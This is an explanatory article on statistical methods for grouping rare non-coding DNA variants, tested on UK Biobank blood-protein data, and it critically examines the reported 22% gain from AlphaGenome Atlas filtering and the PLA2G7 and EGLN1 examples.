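*A comprehensive comparison of multilocus association methods with summary statistics* also found that ACAT performs poorly when many variants have weak effects. In groups of 200 rare variants, half of which affected the trait, SKAT's lead in power over ACAT grew from 1.7% to 56.9% as the share of the trait that the variants explained fell from 1% to 0.3%.

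Burden tests of unfiltered regions can do very badly on real data. Liu and colleagues tested windows of 4,000 letters across the genomes of 1,860 African American participants in a US heart study. For lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood, ACAT-O found 153 significant windows, ACAT-V about 120, SKAT 103 or 127 depending on the weights, and the burden test at most 8. The significant windows overlapped and all lay in one stretch of chromosome 6, so they are not separate discoveries. The researchers suggest that the burden test found so few because the windows contained too few variants with effects, or variants with effects in opposite directions.

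### How harmless variants dilute a signal

A hypothetical region in front of gene Q shows how large the problem can be. It has 500 rare variants with four carriers each, and nobody carries more than one. Four of the variants lower protein Q by 1.7 SD, and the other 496 have no effect.

A burden test on the whole region includes 2,000 carriers, of whom only 16 have a variant that affects the trait. The scores of those 16 add up to −1.7 × 16, or −27.2, and dividing by √2000 gives an expected *z* of −0.6. Random variation alone would often produce a result that large.

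| Variants in the mask | Carriers | Expected *z* | *P* value at that *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 2,000 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| The 4 that matter | 16 | −6.8 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The 4 that matter and 5 harmless ones | 36 | −4.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Only 2 of the 4 | 8 | −4.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

In their 2025 protein study, Hawkes and colleagues required a *P* value below 8.71 × 10⁻⁹ for grouped variants, which corresponds to a *z* of about 5.75 in either direction. Only the mask with exactly the right four variants would be expected to pass. The third mask fails because the filter kept five harmless variants, even though it removed 491 others. The fourth fails because the filter was too strict and removed half of the real signal.

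The two kinds of mistake fit into one formula. Let recall be the share of the 16 important carriers that the mask keeps, and precision the share of carriers in the mask who have an important variant. Then

$$z = -6.8 \times \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{precision}}.$$

Halving either one therefore moves the expected *z* toward zero by the same amount. In this region, a mask would still pass the threshold if it included one harmless variant (expected *z* of −6.1) or missed one of the four real ones (−5.9), but not if it did both (−5.1). Even a mask whose expected *z* passes would sometimes fail, because the actual *z* varies by about 1 in either direction from one sample of people to another.

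The other tests would not detect an association in the unfiltered region either. Each of the 500 variants has fewer than ten copies, so ACAT-V would pool them and become the same burden test. SKAT would do slightly better, with a typical *P* value of about 0.07. For the mask containing five harmless variants, SKAT would do much better than the burden test, with a *P* value of around 10⁻⁸, which just misses the significance threshold. That holds only if the software does not pool such rare variants first.

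A filter helps only if it contains real information about which variants matter. Keeping five of the 500 variants at random would give only about a 4% chance of including any of the four that matter. The example is modeled on the Atlas analysis, in which the AVI filter reduced the number of variants in a region near the gene *PLA2G7* from 526 to four.

A poor filter can hide a real association, but it should not create false ones. Wu and colleagues explain that SKAT's false-positive rate stays controlled with any weights that researchers fix in advance without using the trait data. Filtering sets every weight to 0 or 1, while some other methods use predicted effects as graded weights. The AVI model was trained on population frequencies and not on anyone's protein levels, so it meets the requirement that weights be set without the trait data. Researchers who tried several filters and reported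 only the best result would violate that requirement, unless they counted every attempt as a separate test.

### Drawing masks in non-coding DNA

In coding DNA, the gene is a natural way to group variants. A researcher can take all the variants in a gene that end its protein early, or all those that change one of the protein's building blocks. Regeneron Genetics Center's *File Formats* describes how software represents these groups in three files. The first labels each variant with a gene and a category, such as "missense", the second lists the variants in each gene, and the third lists the categories in each mask. A prediction filter can work the same way, by giving the top-scoring variants their own category.

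For variants outside the coding sequence, researchers have to decide where each group begins and ends. Hawkes and colleagues used several kinds of mask in the 2025 protein study.

| Mask | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Untranslated regions | The non-coding ends of a gene's RNA | Short, so they may contain few carriers |
| Upstream and downstream regions | DNA within 5,000 letters of the untranslated regions, including promoters | Regulatory sequences make up only part of it |
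| Introns | The segments that splicing removes, with predicted splicing variants in a separate group | Often very long, with many harmless variants |
| Regulatory regions between genes | Known or suspected enhancers and similar elements | The gene they regulate may be unclear |
| Sliding windows | Every stretch of 2,000 letters, starting a new one each 1,000 letters | The boundaries have no biological meaning |

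Sliding windows don't require knowing where the regulatory sequences are. Each window is 2,000 letters long and overlaps the next by half, so any element up to 1,000 letters long fits completely inside at least one window. But a transcription factor's binding site is usually only around ten letters long, so harmless variants elsewhere in the window can easily obscure the few important ones.

The most informative masks in the 2025 study were narrow. Among masks assigned to the protein's own gene, those covering untranslated regions at the start of genes were over-represented in the significant results, with an odds ratio of 6.4. The odds ratio for masks of predicted splicing variants in introns was nearly 30.

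Hawkes and colleagues also filtered some masks with the older scores CADD, GERP (which measures conservation across species) and JARVIS (which estimates how little variation a region tolerates). These filters added little. Of the 357 independent non-coding associations, 18 appeared only when selecting highly conserved positions with GERP, and 16 only when selecting highly constrained ones with JARVIS. The Atlas analysis filtered masks with AVI and AlphaGenome predictions instead.

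### What REGENIE does

The Atlas researchers ran their tests in REGENIE, the Regeneron Genetics Center's free program for large genetic studies. Its functions include burden, SKAT and ACAT tests. The program works in two steps, the first of which predicts each person's trait from variants across the whole genome.

The first step typically uses about 500,000 variants, mostly common ones, in blocks of 1,000. For each block, REGENIE predicts the trait five times with ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated effects towards zero, using a different amount of shrinkage each time. A second round of ridge regression combines the resulting 2,500 predictors into one prediction per person. To avoid fitting noise, the program checks its predictions on people it left out when estimating the effects.

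In the second step, REGENIE subtracts the prediction from the trait and tests each variant or group against what remains. It leaves the chromosome under test out of the prediction, because including it might remove some of the effect being tested. If gene Q is on chromosome 7, for example, REGENIE subtracts only the part of the prediction that comes from the other chromosomes.

The subtraction also helps when participants are related. Two sisters who both carry variant A may have similar protein levels because they share many other variants, so they are not fully independent evidence about A. Subtracting the predicted contribution of those other variants reduces this problem. In simulations with many relatives, ordinary regression produced too many false positives even after adjusting for ancestry, while REGENIE kept them under control. REGENIE became slightly too strict when half of the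 participants had relatives in the study. Its developers advise against using it for small, closely related populations.

Speed also matters in a study of thousands of proteins. In a test with 50 traits, REGENIE finished its first step in 12 hours, while BOLT-LMM, an older program, took 1,815 hours.

### Covariates and ancestry

Blood protein levels depend on many things besides DNA, so Hawkes and colleagues adjusted for age, age squared, sex, recruitment centre, sequencing centre, time since the blood draw, how long the person had fasted and the batch in which the laboratory processed the sample. They also transformed each protein's measurements to follow a bell curve, keeping participants in the same order. This limits the influence of extreme values and puts every protein on the same scale, so researchers can report effects in standard deviations.

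Differences in ancestry can make a harmless variant appear to lower protein Q. This can happen when the variant is more common in one part of the population, where diet or some other factor also lowers the protein. To reduce this risk, the group's covariates included 40 principal components, which are numbers that summarise the main patterns of genetic similarity between participants.

Principal components describe broad ancestry well but may miss very local patterns, and rare variants are often recent and local. Concerned about this kind of confounding, Hawkes and colleagues did not pool ancestry groups in their 2026 study of height, body mass index and body shape. They limited the initial search to 447,461 UK Biobank participants of inferred European ancestry. The next two largest groups, of South Asian and African ancestry, each had fewer than 10,000 people, which the researchers considered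 too few for a separate rare-variant search.

### The significance threshold

Each mask, protein and type of test adds another chance of a false positive. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Liu and colleagues tested about 1.3 million windows, so they used a threshold of 3.75 × 10⁻⁸.

The 2025 protein study involved about 123.6 million aggregate tests, or more than 42,000 per protein. A Bonferroni correction would put the threshold at 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is stricter than necessary because the tests overlap. Neighbouring windows share half their DNA, and several masks may include the same variants. Hawkes and colleagues instead used simulations to set the threshold at 8.71 × 10⁻⁹. If none of the groups had any effect and the *P* values were accurate, about one of the 123.6 million tests would pass this threshold by chance.

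Adding filtered masks increases the number of tests, but this only slightly raises the *z* needed for significance. Doubling the number of independent tests would halve the Bonferroni threshold, which in this range raises the required *z* from 5.75 to 5.87. In the invented region, a perfect filter would improve the expected *z* from −0.6 to −6.8. A filter could therefore be worth adding even if it helps in only a small share of regions.

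### Conditional analysis

One real effect can produce many significant tests. The four important variants near gene Q might all fall within two overlapping windows and the upstream mask, which would give three associations with the same cause. The signal could also come from a nearby common or coding variant in linkage disequilibrium with the tested variants.

Conditional analysis deals with both problems by adding the competing explanation to the covariates:

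$$y_i = \alpha + \beta B_i + \gamma h_i + \text{covariates} + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here *h* is the number of copies of the nearby variant, or the burden from another group. If the association with *B* disappears once *h* is in the model, there is no good evidence that *B* has a separate effect. The 2025 protein study adjusted for common and coding variants in this way.

The 2026 study used a forward stepwise procedure to choose among overlapping groups. Such a procedure generally adds the strongest association to the model, tests the remaining groups again, and repeats until no remaining group passes the threshold. The groups it selects are the conditionally independent associations. In the example, the upstream mask and the two windows would together count as one association.

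Sometimes a single variant explains only part of a group's association. The Exeter researchers had previously linked height to a group of highly conserved variants in and near *MIR497HG*, a gene for regulatory RNA. In the larger 2026 study, they found that a single inserted DNA letter nearby, with an estimated effect of 3.8 cm, explained part of that association. Conserved variants in the gene's promoter were still independently associated with height (*P* = 7 × 10⁻¹²).

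The procedure can only adjust for variants that the sequencing detected, so an undetected variant can still make one effect look like several, as probably happened with CD177. If a filtered mask and an unfiltered one both capture the same effect, the procedure will usually keep the one with the smaller *P* value. It can therefore keep a filtered mask for an association that the unfiltered mask would also have found, so counting the associations assigned to filtered masks can overstate how many new ones the filter has found.

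## The protein analysis: design and main result

Hawkes and his colleagues at Exeter had already searched the protein data without the Atlas in a 2025 study. They linked 357 groups of rare non-coding variants to blood proteins, but only 10 of the groups (2.8%) gave their smallest *P* value in a burden test, compared with 38.6% of groups of coding variants. Burden tests work best on variants that act in the same direction, so the low share suggested that the non-coding groups contained many harmless variants and mixed variants that raise a protein with others that lower it. The researchers expected better annotation (information about what each variant does) to uncover more associations.

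The Atlas provides annotation of this kind, and Hawkes used it to repeat the search with smaller groups.

### What the 2025 study found

The 2025 search covered a million letters on either side of each protein's gene, so a regulatory region between two genes could count as a candidate for both proteins. Of the 357 associated groups, 125 were in the protein's own gene or right beside it. The others were elsewhere in that range, often in or near a different gene, so it is less clear how they affect the protein.

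In 283 of the groups, at least one variant also passed the significance threshold when tested on its own, and 98 contained a variant that the researchers had already identified as an independent signal. A single strong variant could explain many of these group associations, but it is a less likely explanation for the 74 groups in which no variant was significant alone.

Including sliding windows raised the number of non-coding associations from 81 to 109 among the 34 proteins with a sliding-window association. One window inside the gene *LAMP3* was associated with the level of the LAMP3 protein, although Ensembl, a standard genome database, listed no regulatory region there.

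The group had no second dataset in which to replicate the findings, but an indirect check suggests that measurement faults did not cause most of the associations. Olink's measurements agree well with those of a rival technology, SomaScan, for 261 of the 1,026 proteins in the final analysis. These 261 proteins, 25.4% of the total, had 37.5% of the non-coding group associations. If measurement faults had caused most of the associations, the associations should have been less common among these proteins.

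The locations of the associations also made biological sense. Those found with sliding windows were most concentrated in DNA active in blood vessels, followed by DNA active in the liver, which releases many of the proteins in blood.

### How the Atlas analysis changed the masks

The new analysis covered 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 UK Biobank participants, according to Switzerland Omics. Like the 2025 study, it included variants with a frequency below 0.1%. The researchers narrowed conventional non-coding masks, such as the region upstream of a gene, to the variants in the top 1% of AlphaGenome or AVI predictions. For comparison, they tested the full masks and versions filtered with an older score, JARVIS.

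| Version of the mask | Variants it keeps | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All rare variants in the region | Location |
| JARVIS | Those with a high JARVIS score | How little variation the area tolerates, its sequence and its known regulatory sites |
| AlphaGenome | Those in the top 1% of predictions | Predicted changes in gene regulation |
| AVI | Those in the top 1% of AVI scores | Predicted changes in gene regulation, combined with conservation |

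The AlphaGenome and AVI filters can select different variants. Suppose AlphaGenome predicts that variant A, the invented change in front of gene Q, greatly reduces the gene's activity, which puts it in the top 1% of predicted effects, but other mammals often have different letters at that position. The AlphaGenome filter would keep variant A, while the lack of conservation could keep it out of the top 1% of AVI scores. Since a change in a blood protein may have little effect on survival, a filter that ignores conservation could well find associations that AVI misses.

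Keeping 1% of the variants would reduce the total in the 2025 study's masks from about 182 million rare variants to about 1.8 million. A mask with 500 variants would keep about five on average, but the number would vary a lot between regions. An enhancer with many sensitive positions might keep dozens, while a stretch of DNA with no function might keep none.

The filtered masks may underrepresent insertions and deletions, because the Atlas includes only those that earlier databases had recorded. The masks would leave out any that first appeared in UK Biobank, unless the researchers ran AlphaGenome on them separately.

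The researchers then ran the burden, SKAT, ACAT-V and ACAT-O tests on the masks in REGENIE, and counted the associations that were conditionally independent.

The study-wide significance threshold was probably close to the 2025 threshold of 8.71 × 10⁻⁹. An unfiltered mask near the gene *PLA2G7* had a *P* value of 1.10 × 10⁻⁸, which missed the study-wide threshold and would also have narrowly missed the 2025 one.

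The participants and proteins are harder to match between the two studies. The 2025 paper reports protein data for 54,189 people after quality control, but its main analysis used only the 46,362 of inferred European ancestry. If the Atlas analysis used all 54,189, its *z* values for a given effect would be about 8% larger than those in the 2025 paper's main analysis, because precision grows with the square root of the sample size.

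The Atlas analysis also covered 2,028 proteins, about twice as many as the group's 2025 study, which kept 1,026 after removing those with signs of missing variants. Only 1,644 proteins had passed the 2025 study's check for sequencing coverage, so the Atlas set probably includes several hundred that would have failed it. As with CD177, poor coverage could inflate the number of associations from both filtered and unfiltered masks.

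For these reasons, the total from the Atlas analysis can't be compared directly with the 357 groups from 2025. The useful comparison is between different masks in the same people. Those people are mostly the ones the research team had already studied, so the new analysis isn't an independent replication of the earlier findings.

### What JARVIS measures

*Prioritizing non-coding regions based on human genomic constraint and sequence context* (Vitsios, Dhindsa and colleagues, 2021) introduced JARVIS, a deep learning model that ranks non-coding DNA by its likely importance. The model's main new component was the genome-wide residual variation intolerance score (gwRVIS), which the researchers calculated from the whole genomes of 62,784 people.

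Like the AVI score's training labels, gwRVIS relies on natural selection keeping harmful variants rare. The method slides a window along the genome and compares how many common variants each window has with how many would be expected from its total number of variants. Suppose windows with 300 variants typically include 30 common ones, but one such window has only 10. Mutations have arisen there at the usual rate, but fewer have become common, so many were probably harmful. Geneticists call such a region constrained, or intolerant to variation.

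*Evolving computational paradigms for noncoding variant pathogenicity prediction*, a 2026 review, describes JARVIS as a model with two neural networks. One processes the surrounding DNA sequence, and the other processes gwRVIS together with known features of the region, such as whether the DNA is accessible and whether transcription factors bind there. JARVIS combines their outputs to estimate the probability that a variant is harmful.

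JARVIS does not use conservation across species, which could help it recognise regulatory sequences that evolved recently in humans. Vitsios and colleagues found that it still classified disease-causing variants about as well as conservation-based scores, or better.

gwRVIS is weak for choosing individual variants because it describes a whole window. Suppose variant A breaks a binding site in front of gene Q, and variant B is 20 letters away and breaks nothing. Their windows are almost identical, so they get almost the same gwRVIS value. If both are in the same stretch of accessible DNA, many of the other regional features will match too, and JARVIS would have to distinguish them mainly by the DNA letters around them. AlphaGenome makes a separate prediction for each change, so it can give A a high score and B a low one.

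JARVIS is still a fair comparator because the Exeter group was already using it. In 2025 the researchers kept variants with a JARVIS score above 0.99, and Hawkes and colleagues used the score again in their 2026 study of height, body mass index and body shape. The 0.99 cut-off applies to the model's estimated probability, not to a variant's percentile rank, so many more than 1% of the variants in a constrained region may exceed it. The JARVIS masks can therefore be larger than the Atlas masks for the same region, as they were near *PLA2G7*.

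### The 22% increase

Adding masks based on Atlas filtering to the conventional masks increased the number of conditionally independent associations with groups of rare non-coding variants by 22%.

Switzerland Omics gives the increase only as a percentage, but its review also reports that 241 groups were still significant after a further adjustment for known single-variant associations. If those 241 are what remained of the larger total, that total was at least 241. A 22% increase to 241 starts from about 198, so the gain was at least about 43 groups.

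It could have been considerably larger. The 2025 study found 357 groups for 1,026 proteins, and at the same rate 2,028 proteins would have about 700. A 22% increase on that would be about 155 groups. This estimate is rough because the two studies chose their proteins differently.

Even the smaller figure is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Even if the Atlas masks added 100 million tests, nearly as many as in the whole 2025 study, only about one should pass the 2025 threshold by chance.

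The importance of the increase also depends on whether the baseline included the JARVIS masks. If it did, the Atlas added 22% to what the researchers could find using location and the older filter. If the baseline had only unfiltered masks, JARVIS might have found some of the same associations.

The 2025 results suggest that including JARVIS would not change the result much. In that study, JARVIS added 16 groups to the other 341, an increase of about 5%. If JARVIS raised a baseline of 100 to 105 in the new analysis, the Atlas total of 122 would still be 16% higher.

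### Why Atlas masks account for 73% of the final list

The researchers then made the analysis stricter by adjusting for known single-variant associations, including those with rare variants and somewhat more common, low-frequency ones. Of the 241 groups that remained significant, 177 (73%) came from Atlas masks.

The adjustment matters because many groups in the 2025 study contained a variant that was significant alone. For example, if a mask in front of gene Q includes a variant that has 60 carriers and is already linked to protein Q, that variant could make the whole group significant even if the others have no effect. With that variant as a covariate, the group stays significant only if the remaining carriers also tend to have unusual protein levels. The 241 groups are therefore better evidence of effects that single-variant testing had missed.

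Atlas masks account for 73% of the associations but increased the total by only 22%, because an Atlas mask can take the place of a conventional mask for an association that the researchers would have found anyway.

Suppose the conventional masks produce 100 independent associations, and adding the Atlas masks raises the total to 122. In 67 of the original 100, the Atlas version of the mask gives a smaller *P* value than the conventional one, so the conditional analysis lists the Atlas version instead.

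| Type of association in this example | Number | Mask on the final list |
|---|---|---|
| Found only with the Atlas masks | 22 | Atlas |
| Found either way, but stronger with an Atlas mask | 67 | Atlas |
| Found either way, but stronger with a conventional mask | 33 | Conventional |
| Total | 122 | 89 Atlas, 33 conventional |

The Atlas masks account for 89 of the 122 associations, or 73%, but only 22 of the 122 are additional. The 22% increase is how many more associations the researchers found, while the 73% is how often an Atlas mask was the best available description of an association. In the real analysis, the two percentages also refer to different lists, because the 73% applies only after the adjustment for single variants.

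The 22% is also a net figure. A filter can split one association into two, or merge two into one, for example if two neighbouring windows had each captured part of an effect that a single filtered mask captures completely. An increase from 100 to 122 might therefore include more than 22 new associations and a few lost ones.

The 67 replaced associations in the example would still be an improvement, because a researcher who wants to know why a region affects protein Q would much rather start with five candidate variants than with 500. But they would make existing findings easier to follow up rather than add new ones.

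In the other 64 of the 241 groups, a conventional mask gave a stronger result than the Atlas masks. The top-1% filter may have removed variants that matter, or so many variants in the region may have had effects that a strict filter excluded useful carriers. Researchers who tested only the Atlas masks would probably have missed some of these associations, so the filtered masks work best alongside conventional ones.

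### From ACAT-V to burden and SKAT

With the Atlas masks, the strongest results also came less often from ACAT-V, which is designed for groups where only a few variants matter, and more often from burden tests and SKAT. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the Atlas masks contain a higher proportion of variants with real effects.

That interpretation fits the simulations by Liu and colleagues, in which ACAT-V did best when few of the variants had an effect, and a burden test or SKAT did best when half of them did. Suppose a region has 200 rare variants, of which 10 (5%) affect the protein. ACAT-V should do best there. If a filter keeps eight of those 10 and eight variants with no effect, the share rises to 50%, and a burden test or SKAT should do best.

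It also fits the researchers' 2025 proposal that burden tests were so rarely the best choice for non-coding groups because those groups contained harmless variants and variants with opposing effects. The Atlas filter directly addresses only the harmless variants. A high AVI score does not show whether a variant raises or lowers a protein's level, so a filtered mask may still contain variants that work against each other.

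In the 2025 study, about 65% of the rare non-coding variants with a significant association lowered the protein's level. If a large group had that mixture, with effects of equal size and equal numbers of carriers, the burden test's signal would shrink to 30% of its full strength, because the 35% of carriers whose variants raised the level would cancel out another 35%. SKAT would not lose signal in this way. A higher share of functional variants could therefore easily explain the shift towards SKAT by itself, but the shift towards burden tests also requires the variants in many groups to act mostly in the same direction.

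Variants in a small group might all act in the same direction for good biological reasons. For example, variants that break the same binding site in front of a gene should all reduce that gene's activity. Small groups are also more likely to be consistent by chance. If each variant has a 65% chance of lowering the protein, four independent variants would all act in the same direction about one time in five, but 20 variants almost never would.

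Group size may also explain some of the shift. If a filter leaves only one variant in a mask, the burden test, SKAT and ACAT-V all give the same *P* value, so their ranking means little. ACAT-V also becomes a burden test when every variant in the group has fewer than ten copies. A comparison limited to masks with several variants, some with at least ten copies, would be stronger evidence that the filter had concentrated the functional variants.

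### How the announcement describes the result

Google DeepMind said publicly that Hawkes had found "22% more non-coding genetic associations" by grouping rare variants, and that statistical noise would otherwise have hidden them. The University of Exeter uses almost the same words. According to Switzerland Omics' summary, the claim in the manuscript is more specifically about conditionally independent associations between blood proteins and groups of rare non-coding variants.

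Neither public account explains that the 22% is relative to the number of associations with groups of rare variants. That baseline excludes most known non-coding associations, because they involve common variants, which researchers can test one at a time without the Atlas. A 22% increase on the 357 groups in the 2025 study would be about 79 more. The same study also found 604 associations with single rare non-coding variants and more than 3,000 with variants above 1% frequency, coding and non-coding together, so another 79 would be a small addition to the total.

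The announcement's phrase "would otherwise not have been detectable" is reasonable if it means that the conventional masks did not detect these associations in these data, but too strong if it means that no other method could. Single-variant tests might have detected some of them, which is presumably why the researchers adjusted further, leaving 241 groups. Others, including the association for the unfiltered *PLA2G7* mask, narrowly missed the threshold without the Atlas, and a somewhat larger study might have found them without a filter.

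The announcement also credits Hawkes with pinpointing "specific regulatory variants driving the abundance" of proteins such as PLA2G7 and EGLN1. An aggregate test identifies a group of variants whose carriers tend to have higher or lower levels of a protein. If one of four variants in a group has no effect, the group can still be significant, and the test doesn't show which variant that is. To identify it, researchers would need more carriers of each variant, or a laboratory experiment that changes one DNA letter at a time.

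## Two genes in detail: PLA2G7 and EGLN1

Google DeepMind used the proteins PLA2G7 and EGLN1 to illustrate what the Atlas added to the protein analysis. The announcement gives no figures for either, but Switzerland Omics reports enough about PLA2G7 to show how the filter affected its results.

### From 526 variants to four

The researchers tested three versions of the same region upstream of the *PLA2G7* gene, using the same people and protein measurements each time. The last column of this table converts each *P* value to the corresponding *z*.

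| Variants in the group | Number | Test | *P* value | Equivalent *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rare variants | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 |
| High JARVIS score | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.6 |
| Top 1% by AVI | 4 | Burden | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.4 |

The full group just missed the study-wide threshold. Since *z* grows roughly with the square root of the number of participants, a cohort 1 or 2% larger would have given the full group an even chance of passing the 2025 threshold. Matching the AVI result without a filter would have taken about two-thirds more participants.

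SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (2026) describes this case as narrowing 526 candidates to four. That is accurate, but JARVIS had already cut the list to 33, with a *P* value that would easily have passed the 2025 threshold. The Atlas gave a stronger signal and a much shorter list of variants to follow up, but *PLA2G7* is not a clear case of an association that only the Atlas could find.

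*PLA2G7* is also a hand-picked case, so it mainly illustrates a success and isn't strong evidence for AVI. A filter that kept four of the 526 variants at random would have a 0.8% chance of keeping any particular one. But the analysis produced a few hundred associations, and at that rate a random filter would keep the right variant in two or three regions out of 300. The evidence that the filter works comes from the 22% gain across all the proteins.

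### How many people are behind the result

The four variants lowered the protein by an average of 1.73 SD. Switzerland Omics does not say how many people carried them, but the effect and the *P* value allow a rough estimate. A two-sided *P* value of 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ corresponds to a *z* of about 7.37, so

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1.73}{7.37} \approx 0.235, \qquad \text{carriers} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{SE}^2} \approx 18.$$

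This is a back-calculation, not a count from the researchers. It assumes that the protein level still has a variance of 1 after adjusting for age, sex, common variants and other factors. If those factors explain a quarter of the variation, the estimate falls to about 14 people. Either way, the association is based on fewer than 20 of the roughly 54,000 participants.

The small number of carriers makes the size of the effect uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.2 to −1.3 SD. The *P* value already takes the number of carriers into account, so the small number is not a reason to doubt the association.

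An effect of −1.73 SD puts the average carrier below about 96% of participants. Hawkes and colleagues report in the supplement to their 2025 study that coding variants predicted to disable a gene lowered the level of its protein by 1.80 SD on average, which left carriers with about half (47.3%) of the usual amount. Missense variants lowered it by 1.05 SD. The *PLA2G7* variants therefore look about as severe as losing one of a gene's two copies.

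That comparison is loose, because the amount of protein in a standard deviation differs from one protein to another. −1.73 SD could mean half the usual amount of PLA2G7 if levels vary a lot between people, or it might mean 60 or 70% if they vary less. A better comparison would be with people in the same cohort who have a disabling coding variant in *PLA2G7* itself.

### Four variants or mostly one?

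Eighteen carriers average four or five per variant, but the unfiltered result suggests they are not spread so evenly. In the invented region near gene Q, no test came close to detecting four such variants among 500 when each had four carriers. The real region has similar totals, yet it reached 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ without a filter.

One explanation is that ten or more of the carriers share a single variant. ACAT-V would then test that variant separately, and its small *P* value could keep the combined *P* value small even with hundreds of harmless variants in the test. Another explanation is that some of the 522 discarded variants also affect the protein.

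The first possibility affects how to interpret the result. With an effect of −1.73 SD, a variant with about 14 carriers would have had a better than even chance of passing the 2025 threshold for single variants on its own. The other three variants might then contribute little or nothing, and the result would effectively be a single-variant finding. If instead each variant has four or five carriers, none could have passed alone (the expected *P* value would be around 2 × 10⁻⁴), and grouping was essential. The number of carriers and the average protein level for each variant would show which is the case.

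The distribution of carriers also affects how to interpret the burden test having given the best result. If carriers were spread evenly across the four variants, that result would be good evidence that the variants act in the same direction, but it would be very little evidence about the other three if nearly all the carriers had the same one.

### Does the prediction match the direction?

The lower protein level in carriers confirms that at least some of the four variants affect that level, or sit on the same stretch of DNA as something that does. It does not confirm that AlphaGenome predicted what the variants do, because AVI scores have no direction.

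Neither Google DeepMind's announcement nor Switzerland Omics' review lists the molecular effects that the Atlas predicts for the four variants, so these accounts don't show whether the predictions agree with the lower protein level. Anyone with the variants' positions can easily check this, because the Atlas stores the signed predictions behind each AVI score.

The *TAL1* mutations in leukaemia provide an example of predictions that agree with one another. For one inserted sequence, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports predicted increases in two chemical marks of active enhancers at the mutation, decreases in two repressive marks near the start of the gene, and more *TAL1* RNA. These predictions also match the known effect of the mutation. The researchers used predictions for blood-forming cells close to the type in which the leukaemia begins.

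For *PLA2G7*, the corresponding pattern would be less accessible DNA near the start of the gene and less *PLA2G7* RNA, especially in the immune cells that make the protein. Predicting the right directions would be weak evidence on its own, because if each prediction had a 50% chance of being right, all four would be right by luck one time in 16. A predicted drop that was large in the relevant immune cells and small elsewhere would be more convincing.

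There is some reason to expect AlphaGenome to do well here. According to SiliconANGLE, Žiga Avsec, who leads genomics at Google DeepMind, said the model works well for variants affecting promoters or splicing but less well for enhancers. The region just upstream of a gene includes its promoter, though it can also contain enhancers.

### What PLA2G7 does

*PLA2G7* encodes the enzyme lipoprotein-associated phospholipase A2. Macrophages and other immune cells release it into the blood, where most of it travels on LDL, the particles that carry "bad" cholesterol. The enzyme should be protective because it breaks down platelet-activating factor, a molecule that promotes inflammation. But it also breaks down oxidised fats in LDL, and some of the fragments promote inflammation. This made it hard to guess whether having less of the enzyme would be good or bad for health.

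People with higher levels of the enzyme have more heart disease, so drug developers tested darapladib, which blocks it. Two large trials reported results in 2014, and neither showed a clear benefit. In STABILITY, which enrolled 15,828 patients with stable coronary disease, 9.7% of the darapladib group had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death, compared with 10.4% on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. In SOLID-TIMI 52, which enrolled patients who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina, darapladib also did not reduce major coronary events.

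Human genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. The missense variant V279F, fairly common in East Asia, abolishes the enzyme's activity. In a study of about 90,000 Chinese adults, people with the variant had lower enzyme activity from birth but did not have noticeably less vascular disease. The higher enzyme levels in people with heart disease are probably a marker of something else, such as high LDL, and not a major cause of the disease.

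The announcement describes *PLA2G7* as "linked to aging" but doesn't explain the link. The description is most likely based on research on calorie restriction. In a two-year US trial called CALERIE, healthy adults ate moderately less than usual, and the activity of *PLA2G7* in their fat tissue fell. Researchers then found that mice without the gene had less inflammation in old age and better-preserved thymus tissue, which produces immune cells. Neither finding shows that people with less PLA2G7 age more slowly.

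Studying the carriers in UK Biobank would not answer that question either, because there are too few of them. If the same variants are equally common in all 490,000 sequenced participants, about 160 people have one. If 10% of similar people develop heart disease, about 16 carriers would be expected to, give or take four by chance, so even a reduction of a third would be hard to distinguish from luck. Effects on ageing in general would be even harder to measure. The association is much more useful for understanding how cells regulate *PLA2G7* than for deciding whether to lower it.

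### EGLN1

*EGLN1* encodes PHD2, an enzyme that helps cells respond to a shortage of oxygen. When oxygen is plentiful, the enzyme uses it to attach a chemical tag to a protein called HIF-α, and the cell destroys the tagged protein. When oxygen runs low, the tagging slows and HIF-α builds up. HIF-α then switches on genes that help the body cope, including the gene for erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production.

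As expected from this biology, people with a damaged copy of *EGLN1* can have too many red blood cells, a condition called erythrocytosis. Drugs such as roxadustat and daprodustat block EGLN1 and two related enzymes, and doctors use them to treat anaemia in chronic kidney disease. The drugs raise haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, but they can also increase the risk of blood clots. Many Tibetans have a version of *EGLN1* that helps keep haemoglobin from rising too far at high altitude, although researchers disagree about how it changes the enzyme.

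Google DeepMind's announcement does not give the number of *EGLN1* variants, their location, the size of their effect or whether they raise or lower the protein's level, so the strength of this example is hard to judge.

Blood levels of EGLN1 are also harder to interpret than those of PLA2G7. Immune cells release PLA2G7 into the blood, where it acts, but EGLN1 works inside cells. The small amount in blood probably leaks from damaged or dying cells and may not reflect the amount in the kidney, where EGLN1 would affect erythropoietin. Hawkes and colleagues expected blood levels to represent secreted proteins better, and in their 2025 data, associations in enhancers were more concentrated among proteins that cells secrete or use as signals.

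UK Biobank measured haemoglobin in most participants, so it can be used to check whether the variants matter elsewhere in the body. Carriers should tend to have more haemoglobin if the variants lower EGLN1 in the kidney, and less if the variants raise it. If the cohort has 160 carriers, the number estimated for *PLA2G7*, an average difference of about 0.16 SD would have a 50% chance of reaching *P* < 0.05. A null result would be hard to interpret because the body has other ways to keep haemoglobin steady, but a difference in the expected direction would be good evidence that the variants do more than change the EGLN1 measurement in blood.

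### What would confirm the variants

A reporter assay would be the quickest laboratory test. Researchers would copy the DNA upstream of *PLA2G7*, attach it to a gene whose output is easy to measure, and put the result into macrophage-like cells. They would make one version with the usual sequence and one for each of the four variants. A variant that damages the promoter should reduce the output.

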